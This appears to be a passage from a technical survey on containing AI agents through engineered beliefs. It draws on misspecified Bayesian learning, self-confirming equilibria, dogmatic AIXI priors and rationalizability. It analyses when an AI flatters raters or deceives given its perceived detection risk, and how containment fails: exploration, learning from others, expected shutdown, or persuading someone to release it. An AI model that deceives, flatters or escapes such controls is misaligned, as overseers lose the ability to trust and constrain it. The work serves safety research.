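With α = 40, the slope must be 10/3, and solving the previous equation for σ gives 1/36. The table shows what the seller expects when the high price makes up various shares of its past steps:

| Share of steps at price 10 | Best-fit slope | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 | Price it prefers |
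|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 68.0 | 100.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 3.16 | 67.4 | 83.9 | 10 |
| 2.8% (1/36) | 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 | either |
| 5% | 3.45 | 66.2 | 54.5 | 2 |
| 100% | 3.1 to 3.5 | 53.6 to 60.0 | 20.0 | 2 |

The seller wants to charge the price of 10 more often when the share of periods at that price is below 1/36, and less often when it is above. The share converges to 1/36, and the seller's belief converges to an intercept of 40 and a slope of 10/3.

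The seller can't detect its mistake from total revenue. At these shares it earns (35 × 68 + 20)/36 = 66.7 per step on average, which is exactly what it expects. The two match because the best-fitting slope makes the errors in predicted sales cancel when each is weighted by its price, and an error in sales times the price is the error in revenue. The seller would have to look at each price separately to see that it expects 6.7 sales at the high price and gets 2.

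### If the high price were forbidden

Suppose charging 2 is the inside action and charging 10 is the outside one. The agent goes outside in about 2.8 per cent of steps (278 in 10,000) and never stops doing so, so it fails all three standards of containment. It also earns 48 less per step outside than inside. In the running example, the designer had to hide an outside action that was better for the agent. Here, a model class containing the true demand would have kept the agent inside, since Nyarko showed that a seller with such a class settles on the best price.

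The running example doesn't produce this kind of cycle with a myopic agent. The agent learns nothing about the outside action by taking the inside one, so once it prefers to be inside, its beliefs stop changing and it stays. The monopolist's hypotheses, by contrast, connect the two prices by a straight line, so good sales at the low price raise its estimate for the high one. A designer therefore has to consider what the agent can infer about the outside from its permitted work, and an agent that generalises well will draw many such inferences.

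Narrowing the model class can also stop the movement. If the slope had to be at least 3.4, every hypothesis would predict more revenue at the low price, and the agent would always charge 2. This has the same effect as the low ceiling, even though the narrower class is no closer to the truth.

### Following the share of each action

To show that a share converges even though the actions don't, *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* tracks the shares directly. After each step, the share of an action changes by

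new share = old share + (x − old share)/(number of steps so far),

where x is 1 if the agent has just taken the action and 0 otherwise. This doesn't look like progress, because x depends on the agent's belief and the belief depends on its whole history. But the paper proves that, after enough steps, the posterior is concentrated on hypotheses that fit nearly as well as possible at the current shares. This is true whether or not the shares converge. The current shares therefore determine roughly what the agent believes, which determines what it does next and which way the shares move.

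Each step moves the shares less than the one before, so the proof measures time on a logarithmic clock, on which one unit passes whenever the number of steps grows by a factor of about 2.7. On this clock the shares follow an almost smooth path. For the monopolist, the share of price 10 changes at rate

- 1 − σ when σ is below 1/36;
- −σ when σ is above 1/36;
- anything between these two when σ is exactly 1/36, because the seller is then indifferent.

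Mathematicians call a rule of this kind a *differential inclusion*. It is a differential equation that allows a set of rates at some points instead of a single one.

The main theorem is that over any fixed stretch of logarithmic time, the agent's actual shares eventually stay arbitrarily close to some solution of the inclusion. Small errors could still add up over many stretches, so proving convergence takes a further condition, *global attraction*. A set of shares is globally attracting if, for any chosen distance, there is a single time after which every solution stays within that distance of the set, wherever it started. Each stretch then corrects the errors of the last, and the agent's shares converge to the set with probability 1. The monopolist's 1/36 meets this condition.

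Global attraction guarantees only the long-run share of each action, not when the agent takes it, and the logarithmic clock can lead to long runs of one action. Suppose an operator forces the monopolist to charge 2 for 3,500 steps and then removes the control. The agent's data now strongly support a slope of 3, at which charging 10 looks much better. It would charge 10 about 100 times in a row before that price's share of all steps reached 1/36 and the agent became indifferent. A longer period of enforced good behaviour would make the later lapse longer. After 35,000 forced steps, the run would last about 1,000.

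### Two actions, and three or more

Convergence is much easier to prove when the agent has only two actions, because the share of one action is then a point on a line. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, showed that a myopic Bayesian agent's action shares converge in this case with probability 1 to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Their proof uses the differential inclusion. The agent's preferred action changes at only finitely many points on the line, and between neighbouring points the share always moves in the same direction. The share can't cycle, because it would have to pass the same point in both directions.

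The proof covers finitely many hypotheses and assumes that no two of them fit equally well on either action. The running example violates this assumption because all its hypotheses fit the inside data perfectly, but a myopic agent still settles in that example, for the simpler reason given above. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agent will reach if there are several.

With three actions, the shares themselves can cycle. In an example from *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, the only equilibrium has equal shares, but any small departure from it grows. The shares converge to it with probability zero and instead go round a fixed loop for ever. That example specifies directly which action the agent takes at each belief. Li and Oikonomou constructed another in which the agent maximises its expected payoff.

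Their agent has three hypotheses, each exactly right about one of the three actions. Each action looks poor under one hypothesis, and the agent takes the action for which that hypothesis is currently least probable. As it repeats the action, the hypothesis that is right about it gains probability and the other two lose ground, one by a factor of 4 per step and the other by a factor of 8. The hypothesis that falls faster eventually becomes the least probable, and the agent switches to the action that looks poor under it.

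After each switch, the odds have to move further before the agent switches again. Li and Oikonomou proved that eventually every spell lasts at least 1.5 times as long as the one before. With their numbers the spells roughly double, so each one lasts about as long as the whole history before it. The share of each action swings between about 14 and 57 per cent and never converges. If one of the three actions were forbidden, the agent could avoid it for the last 7,500 of 10,000 steps and then take it for the next 10,000.

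*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* proves that, even with many actions, beliefs converge with probability 1 if a single number describes each hypothesis, one hypothesis always fits best, and only finitely many beliefs are consistent with equilibrium. The reason is again that a belief confined to a line can't move in a circle. The agent may still alternate between actions. In one of the paper's examples, its belief can settle at 2/3 while it keeps using one action two thirds of the time and another one third.

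The actions settle too if higher beliefs lead to higher actions, higher actions lead to higher beliefs, and every single-action equilibrium is strict. The overconfident worker has this kind of feedback. Self-reinforcing errors thus tend to produce stable behaviour, while self-undermining ones tend to produce actions that never settle. A designer who wants a predictable agent would prefer self-reinforcing errors, provided the stable behaviour is permitted.

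### Agents that never stop experimenting

These results on shares mostly concern myopic agents. A forward-looking agent may never settle in a problem where a myopic one would, because it always sees some further benefit in experimenting. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack showed this in a 2017 paper that Esponda and Pouzo summarise.

This can happen to the self-undermining trading program if it has a third option, to hold, which pays 0.6 for certain but doesn't let it see that day's price. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing one 0. A myopic program bets only if it expects to win more than 60 per cent of the time, so it must be more than 75 per cent sure of one of its two hypotheses. If it starts out 90 per cent sure of the 70 per cent hypothesis, it buys. Two falls in a row reduce its confidence to 62 per cent, and it holds. Because it no longer sees prices, its confidence stays the same and it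 holds for ever. Other sequences of prices take longer, but the program still ends up holding for ever with probability 1.

A sufficiently patient program believes that one of its two hypotheses is true and that more data will reveal which. It expects that, once it knows, it can win 70 per cent of its bets and gain 0.1 per day over holding for as long as it keeps trading, so it is willing to make a few days of poor bets to find out. But its bets move the price against it, and the evidence keeps returning it to uncertainty, where experimenting again looks worthwhile. It therefore bets every day and earns 0.25 on average, when it could have earned 0.6.

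With a correct model class, the patient program would eventually stop investigating, because it would either learn the truth or find that more data weren't worth collecting. Here neither hypothesis is true, so it keeps expecting a discovery that never comes. If holding is the inside action, the myopic program eventually returns to it for good, while the patient program takes the outside action at every step. Holding is an equilibrium, but only under beliefs uncertain enough to give the patient program a reason to keep investigating.

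### Honesty and flattery

Xu and colleagues apply the same kind of feedback to language models. In their model, an AI either answers honestly or flatters the user by agreeing even when the user is wrong. A rater then approves or disapproves. The rater actually approves honesty with probability h and flattery with probability f, but the AI's hypotheses have only one parameter, θ. The AI assumes that the rater approves flattery with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a rater who tends to dislike both.

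If a share s of its answers are flattery, the best-fit value is

θ = s × f + (1 − s) × (1 − h),

and the AI prefers flattery when θ is above one half. Suppose the rater approves each kind of answer less than half the time. An AI that has only flattered learns that θ = f, which is below one half, so honesty looks better. An AI that has only been honest learns that θ = 1 − h, which is above one half, so flattery looks better. The theorem concludes that neither is an equilibrium and that the two form a two-step cycle.

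The cycle describes an AI that refits its model to the results of its latest policy alone. A Bayesian learner keeps its old data, so it need not alternate at every step. Its share of flattery instead converges to the value at which θ is exactly one half:

s = (0.5 − h)/(1 − f − h).

With approval rates of 0.45 for honesty and 0.3 for flattery, the AI flatters 20 per cent of the time, although a correct model would lead it always to be honest. Lowering the approval rate for flattery towards zero reduces this share only to about 9 per cent, because the AI still takes each disapproval of an honest answer as evidence that flattery would do better. Raising the approval rate for honesty above one half removes the cycle, and if the rate for flattery stays below one half, honesty becomes the only equilibrium. Similarly, a contained agent with this kind of model stays inside only if its permitted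 work goes well enough, no matter how badly things go outside.

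## False beliefs that the agent's own behaviour never tests

An agent can keep a false belief for ever, without any conflict with its data, if the belief concerns actions it never takes. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, gave the standard account for games with several players. Reduced to one agent and its environment, a pattern of action is a *self-confirming equilibrium* if some belief meets two conditions:

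1. Every action in the pattern maximises the expected payoff under that belief.
2. The belief correctly predicts the results of those actions.

The agent's belief may be wrong about every action it doesn't take, even without misspecification. Suppose the agent in the running example has no ceiling on its beliefs. It considers two hypotheses, that the outside action yields a payoff with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and gives the first a prior probability of 0.6. The second is true. The agent expects 0.44 from going outside and 0.5 from staying in, so if it is myopic it stays inside forever. One payoff outside would have raised its estimate to 0.64. Esponda and Pouzo distinguish an agent in a self-confirming equilibrium, which may have a correct model but lack data, from a misspecified agent, which can misread even the data it has.

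Untested false beliefs last only if they are pessimistic. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) points out that a government that overrates a policy will try it and see it fail, while one that underrates a policy never tries it and so never finds out. In one example, a government chooses high redistribution, which is worth 1.5 to it. Low redistribution would be worth 2 because people would invest more, but the government believes they wouldn't, expects only 1, and never tries it. Similarly, a designer can't contain an agent for long by making the inside action look better than it is, because the agent sees the results of that action at every step, so the false belief has to make the outside look worse than it is.

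People seem to hold many beliefs of this kind. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to split a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers lost money by not knowing which lower offers responders would accept. These losses were three to five times as large as those responders knowingly took by rejecting offers. Subjects usually played only about ten rounds, too few to make testing different offers worthwhile.

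### The high ceiling

If the agent under the high ceiling starts with a uniform prior from 0 to 0.6, it expects 0.3 from going outside. A myopic agent therefore stays inside, and because it gets no data from outside, it still expects 0.3 after a million steps.

A forward-looking agent also takes account of the one-in-six chance that the outside action pays with a probability above 0.5. With T steps left, it compares two quantities:

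- staying inside: 0.5 × T
- going outside once: m + m × V(payoff) + (1 − m) × V(no payoff)

Here m is the payoff the agent currently expects outside, and each V is the value of the remaining T − 1 steps after the agent updates on that result.

The first try costs 0.2 on average. Suppose that this one try revealed the true probability θ, so that the agent could choose the better action from then on. Its average gain per step would be

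∫ (θ − 0.5)/0.6 dθ, from 0.5 to 0.6, = 1/120.

The agent would then need 24 further steps to make up for the expected loss from the try, so an agent with fewer than 25 steps left never goes outside. A single try actually reveals much less, so the agent needs a longer horizon, but 300 steps are enough. One simple rule is to go outside and return for good as soon as failures outnumber payoffs. Under the agent's own prior, this rule earns on average about 0.23 more over 300 steps than staying inside. The best plan earns at least as much, so the agent goes outside at the first step.

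The outside action really pays with probability 0.8. Under the simple rule, early failures still send the agent back inside in about one run in four. Otherwise its estimate rises towards 0.6 and it stays outside. More patient agents tolerate more early failures, and one that waits until failures lead by three returns in only one run in 64. The table shows how the estimate changes with typical results:

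| Outside results so far | Payoff the agent expects outside | Choice of a myopic agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | inside |
| 1 payoff in 1 step | 0.400 | inside |
| 4 in 5 | 0.486 | inside |
| 5 in 6 | 0.503 | outside |
| 8 in 10 | 0.526 | outside |
| 80 in 100 | 0.589 | outside |

Under the low ceiling, the agent never tries, however patient it is. The high ceiling works only if the agent is short-sighted, so a designer would have to guarantee short-sightedness as well as the belief.

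### Beliefs that are hard to test

A false belief can survive even among patient agents if they rarely get the chance to test it. Fudenberg and Levine's *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2005) illustrates this with the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person had to leap into a river. If they drowned, the accuser took their house, and if they survived, the accuser was put to death. The law relied on a belief that the river drowned the guilty more often than the innocent. Threatening criminals with lightning would have been simpler, because it would have needed no judges or witnesses.

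The lightning belief fails because patient young people commit a few crimes to see what happens. To test the belief about the river, somebody has to make a false accusation, and an accuser can act only after a crime. If the law deters crime, even a patient accuser gains little from experimenting, because the next chance to use the result is far off. The paper proves that, in a class of simple games, some priors let beliefs like the one about the river persist however patient the players are.

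A designer could use this by making the outside action available only occasionally. In the high-ceiling example, if the agent could go outside on only one step in 100, it would have 24 opportunities in 2,400 steps, too few to make trying it worthwhile. The protection weakens as the agent's horizon grows, and it requires some control over the environment, which belief-based containment was supposed to make unnecessary.

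### Dogmatic priors for AIXI

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the strongest formal case for containment by belief, and it does not require a short horizon or a restricted model class. The case is constructed for AIXI, which gives every computable environment a positive prior probability, and more to those with shorter programs. Program length depends on the programming language, so the choice of language can strongly favour some environments over others.

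Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the discounted average of its expected future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy π, any AIXI prior U, and any small positive number ε, there is another AIXI prior, which they call *dogmatic*. Under this prior, π's next action is the only optimal one as long as the agent has followed π so far and the expected value of continuing to follow it, calculated with U, is above ε.

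The proof defines an environment D. As long as the agent follows π, D produces exactly the results that U predicts. After the first deviation, D gives a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The dogmatic prior gives D a weight of 1/2 and U a weight of ε/2. While the agent follows π, the two make identical predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. Rescaled to add up to 1, their weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). A deviation is worth nothing in D and at most 1 otherwise, so

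value of deviating ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε < value of following π.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that any deviation leads to hell, so it values deviating at less than 0.01, however patient it is and however good the outside might be. In the high-ceiling example, the agent can return inside after a few failures, so it loses little by trying. In D there is no way back, so the agent can't use what it learns once it is in hell.

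The construction also works without AIXI's enormous range of hypotheses. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a version in which every environment has a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π but punishes any deviation forever. The dogmatic prior moves most of each environment's weight to its twin. The model class does have to include environments with permanent punishment, though. Leike and Hutter name ergodic Markov decision processes, where an agent can recover from any mistake, as an exception. An agent whose horizon keeps growing eventually behaves optimally in that class.

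### A defect read as a containment device

Leike and Hutter describe their results as "entirely negative". Researchers had treated AIXI as a gold standard for intelligent behaviour, and the theorem shows that its behaviour can depend almost entirely on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic AIXI sticks to π and averages one third per bit, which is less than the one half it would average by guessing at random. Leike and Hutter conclude that languages which produce such priors are unnatural and that future work should look for better ones.

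The same theorem is attractive for containment for several reasons. The prior excludes no environment, and every ordinary environment keeps at least ε/2 of its original weight, or 1 part in 200 when ε is 0.01. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value when the true environment is in its class. The agent can therefore learn to judge its permitted work accurately while staying wrong about everything else. A dogmatic model also predicts the agent's own data as well as its undogmatic counterpart does, which makes the agent less likely to reject it in favour of another model.

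However, the theorem holds the agent to one fully specified policy. A designer who could write down a safe and useful π could run it without AIXI. The device becomes more useful if D instead punishes the first action outside a permitted set and lets the agent choose freely within the set. The same proof applies as long as the best permitted policy has a value above ε. The designer still needs a program that recognises every forbidden action. If the agent may send messages to people, a message that persuades someone to release it is a permitted action, and the prior does not discourage it.

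### What ends an untested belief

Both conditions of the theorem can fail. The agent sticks to π only while it expects π to be worth more than ε. If it expects its operators to switch it off soon, it may abandon π because it has almost no further reward to lose. The ceilings in the running example have the same weakness. With a uniform prior under the low ceiling, the agent expects 0.15 from going outside. If the inside payoff fell to 0.1, the agent would leave, and its estimate would then rise towards 0.3 and keep it outside. As in the model of honesty and flattery, the permitted work has to stay rewarding, even when operators want to restrict or retire the system.

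The theorem also covers only an agent that has never deviated from π, and real systems make errors. Suppose a fault makes the myopic agent under the high ceiling go outside once in 1,000 steps. After about 6,000 steps it will typically have six outside results. If five of them are payoffs, it expects 0.503 outside and goes there deliberately. A dogmatic prior is more fragile, because D predicts a reward of exactly 0 after any deviation. A single positive reward after one slip reduces D's probability to zero, and the agent returns to its ordinary beliefs. In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion of the theorem on the forum LessWrong, one commenter proposed that operators deliberately override the agent's controls during a learning phase, forcing it to take varied actions until it no longer believed in hell.

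As shown earlier, the low ceiling withstands even a long run of outside payoffs because the model class protects it. The high ceiling and the dogmatic prior are protected only if the agent does not see certain data.

The agent can also get those data from others. If it watches another agent take the outside action six times and receive five payoffs, it learns as much as it would from six tries of its own, provided it thinks it would get the same results. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* discusses a theorem of Hutter's, which similarly implies that a Bayesian agent can learn to act optimally from a history produced by another policy that explores enough. This is a serious difficulty for containing systems trained on human writing, which records the results of many actions those systems have never taken.

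But partial evidence can strengthen a false belief. In another example from Fudenberg and Levine, two countries grant monopolies to a foreign investor, which yields a total welfare of 3 per country in a normal year. Occasionally one country refuses, so the investor puts everything into the other and the country that refused gets nothing. An observer concludes that refusing is disastrous, but if both countries refused together, the investor would still invest and welfare would rise to 4 per country. So if an agent sees a few isolated attempts to go outside fail, it might become more pessimistic about a coordinated attempt that would succeed.

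An agent can also correct a false belief by reasoning, without observing anything that contradicts it. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) strengthens the equilibrium concept by allowing only beliefs that fit what players know about one another's payoffs. The government in the redistribution example could work out that people would invest under low redistribution, because an investment would cost them 1 and return 2. It would then abandon its false belief without trying the policy. Similarly, an agent that knows what the people and programs outside want may be able to predict how they would respond to it. To protect the false belief, the designer would have to remove that knowledge too, even where the agent needs it for its permitted work.

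Finally, an agent may have reason to repeat old experiments if it thinks the world changes. Fudenberg and Levine note that a rational agent eventually stops experimenting if it believes its environment is stable, but that periodic shifts make experiments worthwhile even in the long run. An agent that expects such shifts gives less weight over time to evidence that once made the outside look bad.

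### Agents built to explore

Researchers in general reinforcement learning, the field that studies agents such as AIXI in arbitrary environments, have mostly tried to rid agents of untested beliefs. Before dogmatic priors were introduced, Laurent Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can act suboptimally. Orseau later named one cause the "good enough effect", in which a Bayesian agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and stops exploring.

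The proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses an environment where a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2 at each step, while exploring means going through a long stretch of zero rewards. The agent explores only finitely often, whatever its prior over the computable environments. If the environment changes afterwards so that exploring would lead to a reward of 1 at every step, the agent never finds out. A designer can't rely on this for containment, because the agent may take the forbidden action many times before it stops exploring.

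The usual goal of this work is *asymptotic optimality*, which requires the value of the agent's policy to approach the best achievable value in every environment in its class. An agent that meets this standard can't stay contained by an untested belief when the truth is in its class and going outside is better in the long run. Three designs from this literature would behave quite differently under the two ceilings:

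- *Thompson sampling* draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. Under the high ceiling, the first draw has a one-in-six chance of sending the agent outside. Under the low ceiling, no draw does. Under Leike's version of the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, about one draw in 100 is an ordinary environment without the threat of hell.
- *Knowledge-seeking agents* maximise the information they expect to gain and ignore reward. They learn the value of actions that a reward-seeking agent would never try.
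- *BayesExp*, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, switches between the two aims. It seeks information whenever it could expect to gain more than a certain threshold, and otherwise seeks reward. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

Even the low ceiling can fail to keep knowledge-seeking agents and BayesExp inside. With a uniform prior from 0 to 0.3, an agent expects to gain about 0.05 bits of information about the true probability from one step outside, and none from a step inside. A knowledge-seeking agent therefore goes outside immediately, and BayesExp does so once its threshold is low enough. Neither needs to expect any reward there, so making the outside look unprofitable does not stop them.

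*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still treats the dogmatic prior as a problem that Thompson sampling can reduce. But exploration can be dangerous too. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it already considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet a weaker standard of asymptotic optimality by entering an inescapable trap, because poor rewards are then the best it can achieve.

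## Computing every action that can persist

A designer rarely knows in advance whether an agent will settle, cycle or keep acting on an untested belief. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) covers all three cases with one calculation. It uses the agent's model class, goal and environment to compute a set that includes every action the agent can keep taking forever. The theory comes closest to guaranteeing containment when this set contains only permitted actions, because the agent must then eventually stop taking any others permanently, for any prior that excludes nothing in the model class.

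### Repeated elimination

The method comes from game theory. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) explains that Bernheim and Pearce proposed in 1984 deleting every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about what the opponents will do. Each deletion narrows the beliefs that the other players can hold, which may lead to more deletions. Esponda and Pouzo apply the same idea to a learner, but allow only beliefs that its data could support.

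Let B be a set of actions. The operator Γ turns B into a new set, Γ(B). An action a belongs to Γ(B) if there are

1. a pattern of action σ that uses only actions in B, and
2. a belief that gives positive probability only to the hypotheses that best fit the data from σ,

such that a maximises the expected payoff under that belief.

The procedure starts with all the agent's actions and applies Γ repeatedly. A smaller set allows fewer patterns, and therefore fewer best-fit beliefs, so each round can only remove actions. The actions that remain after every round form the *rationalizable set*. This is also the largest *self-justified* set, meaning a set B that lies within Γ(B).

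An action that is a Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-justified on its own. Data from each of the monopolist's two prices favour the other price, so the two are self-justified only as a pair, and both survive.

The overconfident worker shows the elimination running over several rounds. The worker's best effort equals the return it believes in, and data from effort a lead it to believe in a return of (1 + a)/(2 + a). A mixture of efforts leads to a belief between those that its lowest and highest efforts would produce. Suppose the worker can choose any effort from 0 to 2. Data from these efforts support only returns between 0.5 and 0.75, so the first round removes every effort outside that range. The remaining efforts support a narrower range of returns, and the next round removes more:

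| Round | Lowest surviving effort | Highest surviving effort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.636 |
| 3 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| 4 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

Only the equilibrium effort, about 0.618, survives in the limit. Esponda and Pouzo proved that when a single action survives, behaviour converges to it with probability 1, so we know the worker's effort settles there without tracing its learning step by step.

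Frick and colleagues had already proved a similar result that eliminates hypotheses instead of actions. Their procedure removes a hypothesis if another fits strictly better under every belief over the hypotheses that remain. With probability 1, the agent's beliefs end up confined to the hypotheses that are never removed. In the worker's case, the procedure removes a return of 0.9 in the first round, because 0.75 fits better at every effort from 0 to 2. The result requires the agent's data to vary continuously with its beliefs. An agent with only a few actions usually violates that condition, because its behaviour changes abruptly when its belief crosses a point where it is indifferent between actions. Esponda and Pouzo point out that eliminating actions doesn't require the condition, so their procedure suits a choice between inside and outside.

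### Why every persistent action survives

The proof is short for an agent with finitely many actions. Let L be the set of actions that the agent takes infinitely often. After some step the agent takes only actions in L, so the share of all other actions falls to zero. The earlier results on action shares also apply, so the agent's belief concentrates on hypotheses that fit nearly as well as possible at the current shares.

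The agent takes each action a in L infinitely often, so the steps at which it takes a include an infinite sequence along which both the shares and the beliefs converge. In the limit, only actions in L have positive shares, the belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses that best fit those shares, and a is still optimal, perhaps tied with another action. Every action in L therefore belongs to Γ(L), which makes L self-justified. The rationalizable set contains every self-justified set, so it contains L.

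The argument uses a convergent sequence but doesn't assume that the agent's behaviour converges as a whole, so it also covers agents that cycle for ever. Esponda and Pouzo also prove the theorem for several agents that affect one another's results. For containment, the theorem is stronger than one about the long-run share of steps at which an agent takes each action. An agent that took the outside action at every perfect-square step would take it infinitely often, even though its share of steps would tend to zero. The theorem rules this out if the outside action is not in the rationalizable set.

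### The two ceilings

With the low ceiling of 0.3, one round is enough, because every hypothesis makes the outside action look worse than the inside one. The inside action is therefore best under whatever beliefs it leads to, and it is the only action that survives. The ceiling has to be strictly below 0.5, because at exactly 0.5 the agent could come to think the two actions are equally good, and the outside action would also survive.

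With the high ceiling, an agent that always stays inside could hold a belief of 0.2, which justifies staying in, or of 0.6, which justifies going out. The designer learns only that the theorem rules out neither action.

The rationalizable set contains every action that can persist, but it can also include actions that no agent would keep taking. In an earlier variant of the example, the outside action truly gave a reward with probability 0.4, and the agent considered only 0.35 and 0.6. That agent always ended up inside for good, yet the outside action survives the elimination because always staying inside produces no evidence against 0.6. Since the calculation uses only the limiting share of each action, it treats an agent that never goes out the same as one that goes out at every perfect-square step, although the second agent collects unlimited evidence about the outside.

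### Honesty and deception

Xu and colleagues apply the procedure to an AI that chooses between honesty and deception. Honesty pays a known amount H. Deception pays S if it succeeds and F if someone detects it, where S > H > F. The AI knows these payoffs but not the probability of detection. If it believes that probability to be θ, it expects

(1 − θ) × S + θ × F

from deceiving. Setting this equal to H and solving for θ gives the *critical risk*, at which the AI is indifferent:

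critical risk = (S − H)/(S − F).

With payoffs of 100 for successful deception, 10 for honesty and −100 for detection, which Xu and colleagues use in their experiments, the critical risk is 90/200 = 0.45. They assume that the true risk is higher than this, so honesty really is better for the AI. They also assume that the AI can consider only risks within a fixed range. The surviving actions depend on where that range lies:

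| Range of risks the AI can consider | Payoff it can expect from deceiving | Surviving actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 (wholly below the critical risk) | 80 to 100 | deception |
| 0.1 to 0.6 (straddling it) | −20 to 80 | both |
| 0.9 to 1 (wholly above it) | −100 to −80 | honesty |

If the whole range lies below the critical risk, every hypothesis favours deception, so the first round eliminates honesty. Even if people detected every deception, the AI would raise its estimate only to 0.1 and keep deceiving. If the whole range lies above the critical risk, every hypothesis favours honesty, so the first round eliminates deception. If the range extends to both sides of the critical risk, an AI that is always honest never learns the risk, so it could hold a belief that justifies either action. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but deception is not, because an AI that kept deceiving would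 learn that the risk exceeds 0.45.

The low ceiling corresponds to the range entirely above the critical risk, since both make the forbidden action look worse under every hypothesis. The high ceiling corresponds to the range that straddles the critical risk. In the running example, however, the forbidden action really is better for the agent. Xu and colleagues cover this possibility in a remark on true risks below the critical risk. The same actions persist in each case, but when the range straddles the critical risk, deception also becomes an equilibrium.

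They conclude from the theorem that the range and the critical risk determine long-run behaviour, not the true risk. That is right for the two ranges that lie wholly on one side of the critical risk. When the range straddles the critical risk, the true risk still doesn't change the rationalizable set, but it does affect what a Bayesian AI does. If the true risk is above 0.45, an AI that deceived often enough would learn this and stop, so it deceives only finitely many times. If the true risk is below 0.45, it may deceive forever.

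### Engineering the model class

Xu and colleagues define an AI system as safe if its rationalizable set contains no unsafe action. They contrast this with "Guaranteed Safe AI", a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to verify an AI's policy against a world model and a safety specification. They object that a policy can pass this check and still be catastrophic if the world model is wrong, and that the check doesn't account for what the AI later learns.

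One way to meet their definition is to change the environment. In their model of flattery, where the AI assumes that the two approval rates add up to 1, flattery is eliminated only if the rater approves honesty more than half the time and flattery less than half. With rates of 90 per cent for honesty and 60 per cent for flattery, both can persist, although honesty does much better. A designer may get the rates right for most questions but not all, and flattery remains rationalizable on the rest.

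Xu and colleagues consider this approach brittle and prefer to change the model class, which is their Subjective Model Engineering. If the lowest risk that the AI can represent is above the critical risk, deception never looks worthwhile, whatever the environment. They suggest several ways to build such an AI:

- A separate module estimates risk, and its design prevents it from reporting a value below some floor.
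- The training data include many more examples of failure, ambiguity and caution.
- Researchers locate the circuits in the network that represent the probability of detection, and then remove them or clamp their values.

The change to the training data makes optimistic hypotheses improbable but doesn't exclude them, so this AI would still have a straddling range. The other methods aim to exclude them, but they require someone to establish where a trained network represents a belief and whether its choices depend on that belief alone. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls for precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that researchers could use to measure both in an AI system. It notes that one current measure of agency, based on performance in benchmark tasks, defines neither term.

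The results also don't show that robust alignment requires this kind of engineering, as Xu and colleagues claim it does. Changing only the environment can make their flattery model meet the definition of safety. An AI that knows the true risk also meets it whenever honesty really earns more reward.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem allows the AI to take forbidden actions any finite number of times. Suppose a rater approves 70 per cent of honest answers and 30 per cent of flattering ones, so that only honesty can persist. The AI considers two approval rates for flattery, 0.3 and 0.7, and starts out 90 per cent sure that the rate is 0.7, so it begins by flattering. Each disapproval multiplies the odds of 0.7 by 3/7. Disapprovals have to outnumber approvals by three before honesty looks better, and the AI can return to flattery if the rater happens to disapprove of a few honest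 answers. On average it flatters about nine times before it stops for good.

An agent under the low ceiling avoids this problem, but the designer can see this without the theorem, because no hypothesis gives the agent a reason to go outside. The elimination procedure becomes useful when some hypotheses favour the forbidden action and the data have to rule them out. The designer then has to know how well each hypothesis fits, which requires knowing what the agent's actions really lead to, possibly including the forbidden ones.

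The result can also change if the agent doesn't update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) studies a different rule, under which the agent's beliefs settle so that the probability-weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions fits the data as well as possible. In one example, a Bayesian learner fails to learn the true state, while a learner using the other rule ends up giving it a probability of 7/24.

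Such a rule can undo containment. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the agent sees every toss. The inside action is a bet on heads that pays 1 or 0, and the outside action always pays 0.65. The agent can consider only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. A Bayesian agent becomes certain of 0.75 and bets on heads, so only the inside action persists. Under the other rule, the agent becomes 70 per cent sure of 0.75, because its average prediction is then 0.6. It prefers the certain 0.65 and goes outside at every step. The low ceiling would hold under either rule, because the average of numbers up to 0.3 cannot exceed 0.3.

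The operator Γ, as defined above, compares immediate payoffs, so it removes an action whose only benefit is information, even though a forward-looking agent might take that action many times. For such an agent, the designer would have to include the value of information when deciding which actions are optimal.

The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same. If the rater's approval of honesty later fell from 70 to 40 per cent, flattery would become rationalizable again.

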